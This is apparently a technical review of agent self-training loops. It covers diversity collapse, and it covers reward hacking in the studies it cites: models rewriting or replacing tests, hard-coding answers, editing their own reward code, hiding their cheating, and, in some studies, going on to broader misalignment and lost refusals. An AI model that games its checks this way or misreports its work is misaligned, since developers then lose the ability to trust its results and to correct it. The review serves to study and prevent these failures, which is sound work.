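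The spread of rewards across attempts at the same task often shrank before performance fell. With PPO on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Spikes in the size of the updates came later and usually meant the run would not recover. A shrinking spread can also mean the agent has mastered its tasks, so developers should check it alongside the average reward and pass@k.

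The agent's reasoning also got shorter. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it fell from 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 steps. Agents trained without written reasoning scored about as well, so shorter reasoning may have done little harm there. But in the game with the professions, agents that reasoned did better on unfamiliar names.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that entropy cannot detect. An agent might write "I should check the likely places first" in one attempt and "Let me start with the most promising spot" in the next. Its wording varies, but it writes the same things whether it is looking for a potato or a mug. The researchers call this "template collapse" and separate the two kinds of variation with a standard identity:

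H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input (the task and everything that has happened so far), and Z is the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of H(Z | X), the variety that remains when the input is fixed, and I(X; Z), which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. Ordinary entropy measurements track only H(Z | X), which can stay high while I(X; Z) falls to zero.

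The method estimates how much a piece of reasoning depends on its input by computing the probability the model assigns to that reasoning under each input in the batch. The match is correct if the true input gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, completely generic reasoning would match correctly only 1.6% of the time. The method uses the attempts already collected for training and needs no second model.

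In their runs, this dependence fell before task performance did. Across runs with different settings, a measure of it correlated with success at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. A 0.39 correlation is too weak for a stopping rule, but a clear drop in the measure is a good reason to read some of the agent's reasoning. Both studies used reinforcement learning on small models, mostly in games, so developers would need to test whether the same warning signs appear in a filtering loop.

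### How much variety training removes

The clearest early evidence of narrowing in filtering loops comes from *Progress or Regress?* (2024), in which Wu, Li and Liu described a "self-improvement reversal". They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own correct answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or on both in turn. Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds. In Mistral-7B, which they examined more closely, both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used.

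Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model solved but the first model, fine-tuned on human solutions, had failed in a single attempt. Given 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them, so later rounds had mainly made the model more likely to produce answers it could already reach. This is weak evidence for the study's multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses would usually include the right option, but it is more convincing for mathematics and programming. When they trained on school mathematics and tested on harder algebra, the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems widened.

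Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. They generated 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
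|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models. A filtering loop uses the same kind of training, but on the model's own attempts. The models trained only by reinforcement learning also learned from their own attempts, and they kept much more variety. However, they solved only 50–61% of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think, so they may have kept more variety partly because they improved less.

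When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without written reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 32 points and the models recovered almost none of their lost variety. The loss of variety also reduced the benefit of extra attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the original model's score on school mathematics by 24 points, but raised Think's by only 0.4. Most of that difference was unavoidable, because Think was already right 93% of the time.

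### Does training only sharpen existing abilities?

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when each had many attempts. They concluded that training mostly "sharpens" a model, making it more reliable at what it could already do. This is consistent with the idealised update, which can never raise a probability from zero.

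Other researchers have replied that longer training or better-chosen tasks can add abilities. Some agent results also seem to contradict the sharpening view. Pu and colleagues' trained agent succeeds more often in one attempt than its starting model does in four, and UI-Voyager's pass@k rose along with its pass@1.

The choice of k, the number of attempts per task, explains much of the disagreement. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, four attempts find a solution 4% of the time and 128 attempts find one 72% of the time. Beating the starting model's best of four is a large practical gain, but it doesn't show that the starting model lacked the ability. If the starting model does better at k = 1,000, its advantage may come from successes too rare for users to see in practice.

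*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) extended the question to agents by comparing 14 open models with their base versions on WebShop and two tests of tool use, with up to 128 attempts per task. The base models had received only general pretraining, so the researchers gave them a simple prompt and a more forgiving format for commands. The trained versions usually did better with few attempts, but the base versions overtook them in most settings as the number of attempts grew. On WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B moved ahead at about three attempts, while the base version of the smallest Gemma model had not caught up after 128.

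The per-task results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop resemble the ten-task example:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The "never solved" tasks could still have true pass rates of up to about 2%. Some of the base model's successes may also be luck, since WebShop scores only the final purchase. The models' developers have not fully disclosed their training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

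The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban. PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% and lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. Together with the comparison of released models, this is strong evidence that agents can lose coverage while their single-attempt score rises. It does not show that this always happens, and UI-Voyager is a counterexample within the range of k that its developers tested.

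### Limiting how many examples each strategy contributes

Caps directly limit which successes are selected for training. In the kitchen example, suppose the agent makes eight attempts at each kitchen and developers keep at most one success from each. The fridge kitchens can then no longer dominate the data, and the cupboard search settles at about 16% of attempts instead of disappearing. At that rate, at least one of eight attempts at a cupboard kitchen succeeds about three quarters of the time. However, the single-attempt success rate after three rounds is about 70%, compared with 79% without the cap.

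A cap can also apply to each strategy within a task. If ten attempts with one strategy yield nine successes and ten with another yield five, keeping four successes from each leaves the strategies equally common. But this also stops the loop from favouring the better strategy, so the cap makes most sense when both strategies are sound and their pass rates are similar.

He et al. tested a softer version in their code-editing loop. Without it, the number of kinds of edit fell by 68% between an early point in the run and the end. Giving more weight to rarely used kinds limited the fall to 46% but reduced the improvement in the loop's own score by 0.8%. Also rejecting proposals too similar to recent ones limited the fall to 28% and brought the total reduction in improvement to 1.4%. By comparison, raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 limited the fall only to 61%. These are the best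 available measurements of the idea, but nobody has shown that the results hold in a loop that fine-tunes an agent.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

A KL anchor limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Suppose the reference model uses a strategy in 10% of attempts, and the agent drops that strategy but keeps the others in the same proportions. The divergence rises by log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Dropping one of two equally common strategies would raise it by 1 bit. The usual anchor therefore gives rare strategies little protection when dropping them raises the reward.

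This may help explain the mixed evidence. CANOPY did better with an anchor, and its entropy stayed higher. In *RAGEN*, removing the anchor raised success rates and kept training stable for longer. *RAGEN-2* found that changing the anchor's strength affected entropy more than it affected whether the reasoning depended on the task. An anchor also requires extra computation, because the reference model has to score every attempt. A filtering loop can get some of the same protection by restarting from the original model each round.

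### Widening the data

Varied starting states make it harder for one fixed routine to succeed everywhere. Wang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban with a fixed total number of attempts, divided among more or fewer starting positions. Agents trained with four attempts per position solved 25.4% of puzzles with unfamiliar symbols and 21.5% of FrozenLake tasks. Those trained on fewer positions, with 32 attempts each, solved 20.2% and 18.0%. Results on ordinary Sokoban barely changed. Each score comes from 256 tasks, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

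Reducing the number of attempts further, to one per position, lowered the FrozenLake score to 12.5%, a clearer difference. With fewer attempts per task, the agent is also less likely to solve a hard task even once, so this remedy works best where tasks already have moderate pass rates.

Data from other models can reintroduce strategies that the agent has lost. The Olmo 3 Instruct line started from the narrowed Think model and trained on examples from more sources, which recovered about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on several models with different training. In their results, however, later stages removed the gain, and the Instruct and Think lines ended with similar variety, so new data may need to be added in every round to have a lasting effect. Such data also takes effort to collect and may damage the agent's other abilities more than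 data the agent generated itself.

### Changing what the agent trains on

Both RAGEN studies tested a filter that drops tasks with little variance in their rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the filter removes tasks that the agent always or never solves. These tasks give little information about which actions are better, but training on them still changes the model through the anchor and other penalties. On FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the highest reward variance delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it during the run.

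In the later study, the filter raised the best PPO score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks that the model had nearly mastered, and it slightly lowered GRPO's score on FrozenLake. Training on fewer tasks also shortened each step by 26–41%. The filter works less well in very random environments, where luck produces much of the spread. A curriculum based on pass rates has much the same effect in a filtering loop.

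Instead, Oh and colleagues changed the sampling temperature for each task. Their method keeps a running estimate of the agent's pass rate on each task. It raises the temperature on tasks below a target rate, to encourage exploration, and lowers it on easier ones. The target rises from 25% to 50% during training. The table averages five runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@128 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@128 |
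|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO, adjusted temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |
| GRPO, adjusted temperature | 39.1% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 81.2% |

The method improved both scores in all four comparisons and required almost no extra computation. Every trained model still had a lower pass@128 than the original, so the method recovered only part of the lost coverage. A filtering loop could use the same rule when it collects attempts, although higher temperatures also produce more malformed commands and careless actions.

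Training can also reward pass@k directly, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) and Tajwar and colleagues (2026) have proposed. Since pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p

With k = 8, a task with a 1% pass rate gets a weight of 7.5, one with a 10% pass rate gets 3.8, and one with a 50% pass rate gets only 0.06. The agent learns to solve more tasks occasionally, but it gets almost no training signal to become reliable at those it already solves half the time. A filtering loop can approximate this objective by multiplying the training weight of each success by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the task's pass rate, estimated from the latest attempts. Developers who need reliable single attempts can start with a large k and reduce it to 1 over later rounds.

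## Detecting and limiting reward exploitation

A filter that keeps successful attempts also keeps every exploit that passes its check. If a software agent passes by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the code, the trajectory enters the training data as a success, and the next round samples from a model that exploits more often. The agent can learn to repeat an exploit, whereas accidental errors in the check only add noise.

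### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose an agent rewrites the tests in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts always pass, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time. By the odds rule, each round multiplies the odds that the agent rewrites the tests by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

| After round | Attempts using the shortcut | Measured pass rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 11% | 65% | 53% |
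| 10 | 63% | 85% | 22% |
| 15 | 96% | 98% | 3% |

A developer who tracks only the pass rate sees steady improvement, while the agent does less and less of the work.

The calculation assumes that the shortcut works on every task, that the honest pass rate never improves, that fine-tuning exactly reproduces the mix of kept attempts, and that the latest model makes new attempts each round. If training raised the honest pass rate to 90%, the odds of the shortcut would grow by only 11% per round. On tasks where honest work passes 10% of the time, the odds would grow tenfold each round, taking the shortcut from 1% to 50% of attempts in two rounds. Exploits therefore spread fastest on hard tasks. A batch of 100 kept attempts also has a 19% probability of containing no example of the shortcut by chance.

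By the same rule, a shortcut declines once it passes less often than honest work, so the gate must catch more than 40% of exploits if honest work passes 60% of the time, and more than 90% if honest work passes 10% of the time. These thresholds apply only if the gate misses exploits at random. If it catches 70% of exploits because it recognises one kind and never recognises another, the second kind grows from 0.3% of attempts to about a third after ten rounds.

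### When exploitation takes over

Real training runs are less predictable than the table suggests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the model could write the function that tested its own code. In the other, it could hard-code answers to the example tests shown in its prompt. The researchers noted the first training step at which at least half the attempts exploited the loophole.

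The starting rate of exploitation did not determine when a model reached the halfway mark. Some models that exploited more often at first took longer to reach it, and repeated runs of the same recipe gave different results. Making more attempts per problem could make exploits take over sooner, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Starting with easy problems could too, and Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce, until late in training. Both techniques also help an agent find real successes, but developers who use them need a more reliable gate.

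The researchers also built a simulator that tracks the share of correct, exploiting and other attempts on each problem. It learns from completed runs how an outcome on one problem changes behaviour on the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median takeover step for eight training recipes with the larger one. The average error was 11%, compared with 24% when they estimated the median from five real runs of each recipe. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator nearly doubled the average time to takeover. This delay is useful, but the method only works if developers already know about the loophole and can detect its use.

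Exploitation can also fade and return. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models often rewrote the tests during the first ten or so training steps, but their new tests contained checks that their own solutions failed. The models then turned to solving the problems properly. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this form of exploitation dominated the rest of training. A developer who measured exploitation only around step 20 would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

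### Countdown-Code: a few bad examples from a teacher

Measuring exploitation precisely requires a task where the true reward is easy to compute. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game. The model must combine several numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57, using each number once. It receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

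The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and the researchers never used it for training. A model can earn the proxy reward without the true reward by making the test always return "True", or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

Khalifa and colleagues started with a common recipe. They sampled about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes produced without being prompted to when it could not find a correct answer. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered data for five passes and trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new problems.

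Without the teacher's data, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during GRPO: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The others improved at the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had not exploited the test under GRPO alone, but after fine-tuning on the teacher's data, their exploitation rates peaked at 80–90% of attempts during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test 96% of the time when it always chose its most probable output, and 85% of the time with random sampling. Its real success rate fell as exploitation rose, so the exploit displaced a skill the model already had.

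Exploitation stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B, even with the teacher's data, and below 20% in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Size alone cannot explain these low rates, since Llama 3.1 8B is as large as the models with the highest rates.

To separate the effect of the share of exploits from that of the amount of data, the researchers fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Higher shares led to earlier exploitation in all three models. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% exploitation at every share. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% exploitation and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 40%, while at 10% and 20% both reached between 45% and 52%.

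The Llama result suggests that the share of exploits matters more than their number. The model mostly resisted learning to exploit the reward when trained on nearly 200 exploits among 15,599 examples, but not when trained on 100 among 2,000. A small, heavily filtered set of successes from hard tasks could be riskier than a large set with more exploits in total.

The teacher's data also affected how the models exploited the reward. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered exploitation through GRPO alone, changed the target number.

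When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the teacher's data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero and real success reached about 78%, the highest of any version they tried. This is strong evidence that a few bad examples can determine whether a susceptible model learns to exploit the reward. But the examples came from a different, stronger model, and GRPO amplified the exploitation, so the experiment does not show how quickly exploits spread when an agent repeatedly filters and trains on its own attempts.

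### From one exploit to others

An agent that learns one exploit may start to use others. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that did so by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Over training, this share rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after GRPO. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10–14%. The models had learned to tamper with a test in one setting and to hard-code answers in another.

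The most direct evidence from a filtering loop comes from 2024, when researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration on four sets of multiple-choice questions that rewarded bad answers, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. In each of 15 rounds, the model gave five answers to each of 100 questions from each set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers. They then tested it on four new kinds of task, including choosing between a correct program and one written only to pass faulty tests.

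Exploitation on the new tasks became 2.6 times as common on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, on a task about hiding a complaint from an email assistant's owner, to 19 points, on a task about choosing programs. The model's private reasoning also referred more often to how someone would grade its answer. But every training question rewarded exploitation, very unlike a normal training set, and the exploits took little skill.

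*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) used a curriculum of gameable tasks. Early tasks rewarded political flattery, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final test gave the model access to the code that computed its own reward. After the full curriculum, the model changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had never been trained to do so. Even at this low rate, a loop needs only a few such successes to start reinforcing a behaviour.

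Whether training on some exploits leads a model to use others varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar ones more often only when the prompt asked them to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so with or without such a prompt.

### Does exploitation lead to wider misbehaviour?

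MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious kind of transfer in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from the development of the company's model, Claude. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that had earned no reward: reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims.

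In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in an open model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and told it about exploits such as ending the program before the tests ran. They evaluated it on scenarios unrelated to code, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect misbehaviour, and whether it would frame a colleague. Misbehaviour in these evaluations rose as the model learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where it never learned to.

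Other experiments with open models found much less misbehaviour beyond reward exploitation. One team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of exploitable coding environments without first teaching them any exploits. Both models learned to exploit the environments and also exploited unfamiliar coding tasks more often, but they scored about zero on nearly all tests based on Anthropic's. Another team trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models and found consistent exploitation but inconsistent wider misbehaviour, most of it in two of the tests.

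The results could differ because of the models, the variety of exploits, or whether the model learned about cheating before training. The team that trained Kimi suspects that its models learned a set of coding tricks rather than a general disposition. Its results give good reason to doubt that exploitation always makes a model broadly worse, but the Llama result suggests that it can. All these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the size of the risk in a filtering loop is unknown.

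### Correct answers can teach exploitation

Removing every exploit from the training data may not be enough. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of them wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong one, and 28% of its solutions did so. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only those without special cases, and inspected the remaining 146. They then fine-tuned the model on these without the system prompt.

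On new problems of the same kind, the model exploited the tests more often than before, although every answer in its training data was correct. Exploitation fell when the prompt was left in the training data. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. The model might consider writing a special case, decide against it, and produce a solution that passes the filter. Training on that solution would then teach the model to consider special cases without anyone suggesting them.

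Readers objected that the published examples focused so heavily on the tests that the result was hardly surprising. The researchers replied that of ten randomly chosen examples, two were as suspicious as the published ones, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Across the full set, 50% mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. These figures show that the published examples were not typical, but they also support the critics' point that the data contained a lot of reasoning about tests. Training on the answers alone would show how much the reasoning contributes.

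The effect also depends on the starting model. The same data increased exploitation in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited often. In all three models, removing the prompt still led to more exploitation than leaving it in.

Some loops sample with one prompt and train with another, as when developers give hints and then remove them. In these loops, an instruction in the sampling prompt such as "you must pass every test" can leave traces even in honest trajectories, and a filter that checks only the final answer cannot detect them.

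### Finding exploits in the data

The pass rate cannot reveal exploitation, so developers need a second measurement. They can include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly, such as coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that any pass is an exploit. If an agent exploits such tasks in 1% of its attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one exploit. Training on these passes would teach the exploit directly, so developers need to exclude them from the training data.

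Reading a sample of kept trajectories can also uncover unexpected exploits. In the o4-mini data, where 1.2% of the kept solutions were exploits, a random sample of about 250 would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading all 15,599 at two minutes each would take 520 hours. It makes sense to begin with the first successes on tasks the agent used to fail, since exploits spread fastest there and o4-mini cheated when it was stuck. After finding one exploit, developers can usually write a rule that searches the rest of the data for similar ones.

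Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. CyberScoop quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". AISI has people review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results.

A model can screen more trajectories than people can, but it has to separate exploits from ordinary mistakes. A program that hard-codes the expected answers to the visible tests is an exploit, but it may pass the same visible tests and fail the same hidden ones as a general method with a mistake in one unusual case. Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to make this distinction, and it agreed with human labels on 75–97% of solutions, depending on the model and benchmark. That is accurate enough to estimate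 a trend in exploitation, but not to use the model as the only filter.

### What the remedies need and cost

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Tests the agent cannot read or change | Someone has to write them, and they may miss other exploits |
| Tamper check | A record of the original files and settings | Misses exploits that leave them unchanged |
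| Reading kept trajectories | People who know the task | Slow, and a sample can miss rare exploits |
| Penalty during training | A detector that runs on every attempt | May favour exploits that the detector misses |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that permits the exploit | The agent still exploits when a prompt permits it |
| Recontextualization | Two prompts, one stricter than the other | Can weaken instruction following |

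Hidden tests and tamper checks are natural first steps because they keep exploits out of the data. In Countdown-Code, every exploit involves changing one of the two files beyond filling in the answer, so automatically comparing the files with the originals catches them all. This comparison would miss hard-coded answers on HumanEval, because the agent can write them without changing the tests. Hidden tests catch most hard-coded answers, but they don't catch an agent that interferes with the machine running the tests. In the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS, GPT-OSS could not overwrite some of the tests, so it learned to replace the program that ran commands with a dummy that always reported success. Running the final tests on a clean machine, with only the agent's solution copied across, prevents this.

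Khalifa and colleagues compared several other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most affected by the teacher's exploits.

| Remedy | Exploitation | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits removed before fine-tuning | Near 0% | About 78% |
| Penalty for exploits during GRPO | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to 0% |
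| Inoculation prompting | Near 0% without the prompt | Fell, then partly recovered |

Cleaning the data gave the best result and requires an exact check only once, before training. The penalty requires detecting exploits on every attempt, but not fully checking correctness. It subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for an exploit, and larger penalties worked better. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. A filtering loop doesn't need to give partial credit, so it can discard any exploit it detects.

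Training continues to reward any exploit that a detector misses. Khalifa and colleagues cite work in which a model under stronger optimization learned to cheat without revealing its intention in its reasoning. Developers should therefore keep some detection methods out of training and use them only for audits.

In inoculation prompting, developers use a training prompt that tells the model the exploit is allowed, then remove that prompt after training. This is meant to teach the model to exploit when someone permits it, and not as a general habit. In Countdown-Code, the model exploited the test in nearly every attempt with the prompt and almost never without it.

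The method also prevented wider misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's experiment. Their prompt described exploitation as acceptable in this case, and the resulting models scored about the same on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to exploit. An earlier replication found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploitation as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described exploitation favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to exploit it misbehaved more than it did without the documents. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them. A model's stated view of exploitation is therefore a poor guide to how training on exploits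 will affect it.

Inoculation can also leave problems that standard tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way behaved well on ordinary questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the two had opposite meanings. The effect was usually weaker, but still present, when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, as they would in a filtering loop.

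Recontextualization reverses the prompts from the GPT-4o-mini experiment. Developers sample attempts with a prompt that discourages exploitation, then train on them with a prompt that permits it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that this reduced four kinds of exploitation, including overwriting evaluation functions and writing special cases for incorrect tests. In the experiment with incorrect tests, sampling with an instruction to write general solutions and training with an instruction to do anything to pass worked best.

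Recontextualization suits a filtering loop well because it only changes the prompts attached to kept trajectories. It does not require a better gate, but it does not replace one either. In an experiment on deception with a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training left 4.4% of answers deceptive and recontextualization left 6.0%. With a detector that caught only 70%, recontextualization did better, but the researchers later found that random prompts worked about as well. Much of the benefit had come from a side effect of the training algorithm rather than from the meaning of the prompts. They also saw some loss of instruction following, which is unsurprising when a model is trained on attempts that don't follow the prompts they are paired with.

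### Removing an exploit after training on it

If an exploit has already entered the loop, developers can add a check for it and roll back to a model from before the exploit appeared. They should also delete the affected trajectories from every round.

Training on more good examples may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Less than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template like those in the training data. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. These experiments used deliberately bad data, not exploits from an agent's own attempts, but a loop produces a similar mixture when a few exploits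 pass the gate among many honest successes. Tests for lingering effects should therefore use the same prompts, tools and file formats as the training tasks, as well as ordinary questions.

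## Checking that safety behaviour survives

A gate that scores only task success discards every attempt that fails because the agent was cautious, so the agent can lose safety behaviour without learning any exploit.

### What the gate does with a cautious attempt

Suppose a user asks an agent to download an invoice, and the link in the supplier's email leads to a phishing page. The page copies the supplier's login screen, steals the password and forwards the visitor to the real site. In six of ten attempts, the agent notices the wrong web address, stops and warns the user. In the other four, it enters the password and gets the invoice. The gate checks only whether the invoice is in the download folder, so it keeps the four attempts that gave away the password and discards the six safe ones. GRPO would also directly lower the probability of the six safe attempts, giving each an advantage of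 −0.8.

A cautious attempt still passes the gate if it completes the task, for example when the agent ignores the link, types the supplier's real address and downloads the invoice there.

Most training sets contain few such hazards, but safety behaviour can fade even without them. If every example shows an agent carrying out a request, fine-tuning can make the model more likely to start work on any request, including a harmful one. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as forgetting and suggests that new training data disturbs parameters that safe behaviour depends on. The opening words of a response seem to matter most. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning on harmless web tasks, the model strongly favoured openings that start the task.

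### Safety before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares released models from three self-training projects with the models they started from. In Absolute-Zero, a single model writes coding problems and solves them, a Python program checks its answers, and the model learns from the results by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests, and the percentage of refusals on RedCode-Gen, which asks for malware.

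| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. HarmBench has only 400 prompts, so some of its drops could be chance, but SALAD-Bench has about 21,000, and its drops are far too large to be chance.

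To see when the decline happened, the researchers repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually throughout. Another agent, which handled customer service, learned by storing past conversations, without any change to its weights. Its safety, by contrast, was stable until about round 60, then collapsed after it received a high rating for an unjustified refund. A test at the end of training would not have shown when either decline happened.

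AgentGen, the second project, trains Llama 3.1 70B on trajectories from automatically generated environments. The model's score on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 agent tasks, also fell.

The third, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and practises on increasingly difficult tasks that another model generates. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The share of cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while on CAPTCHA tests it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. These category figures are rough because there were only about 14 cases per category. The overall rise is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points.

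The agent also stopped refusing some harmful requests. One user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and carried out the request.

### How much of this applies to a filtering loop

Absolute-Zero used reinforcement learning, and its starting models probably had little safety training, since they gave safe responses to only 55–82% of harmful requests. A model with stronger safeguards might lose less of its safety behaviour, or it might lose more because it starts with more. The study also has no comparison with models trained for equally long on other harmless data, so it doesn't separate the effect of self-training from that of fine-tuning in general.

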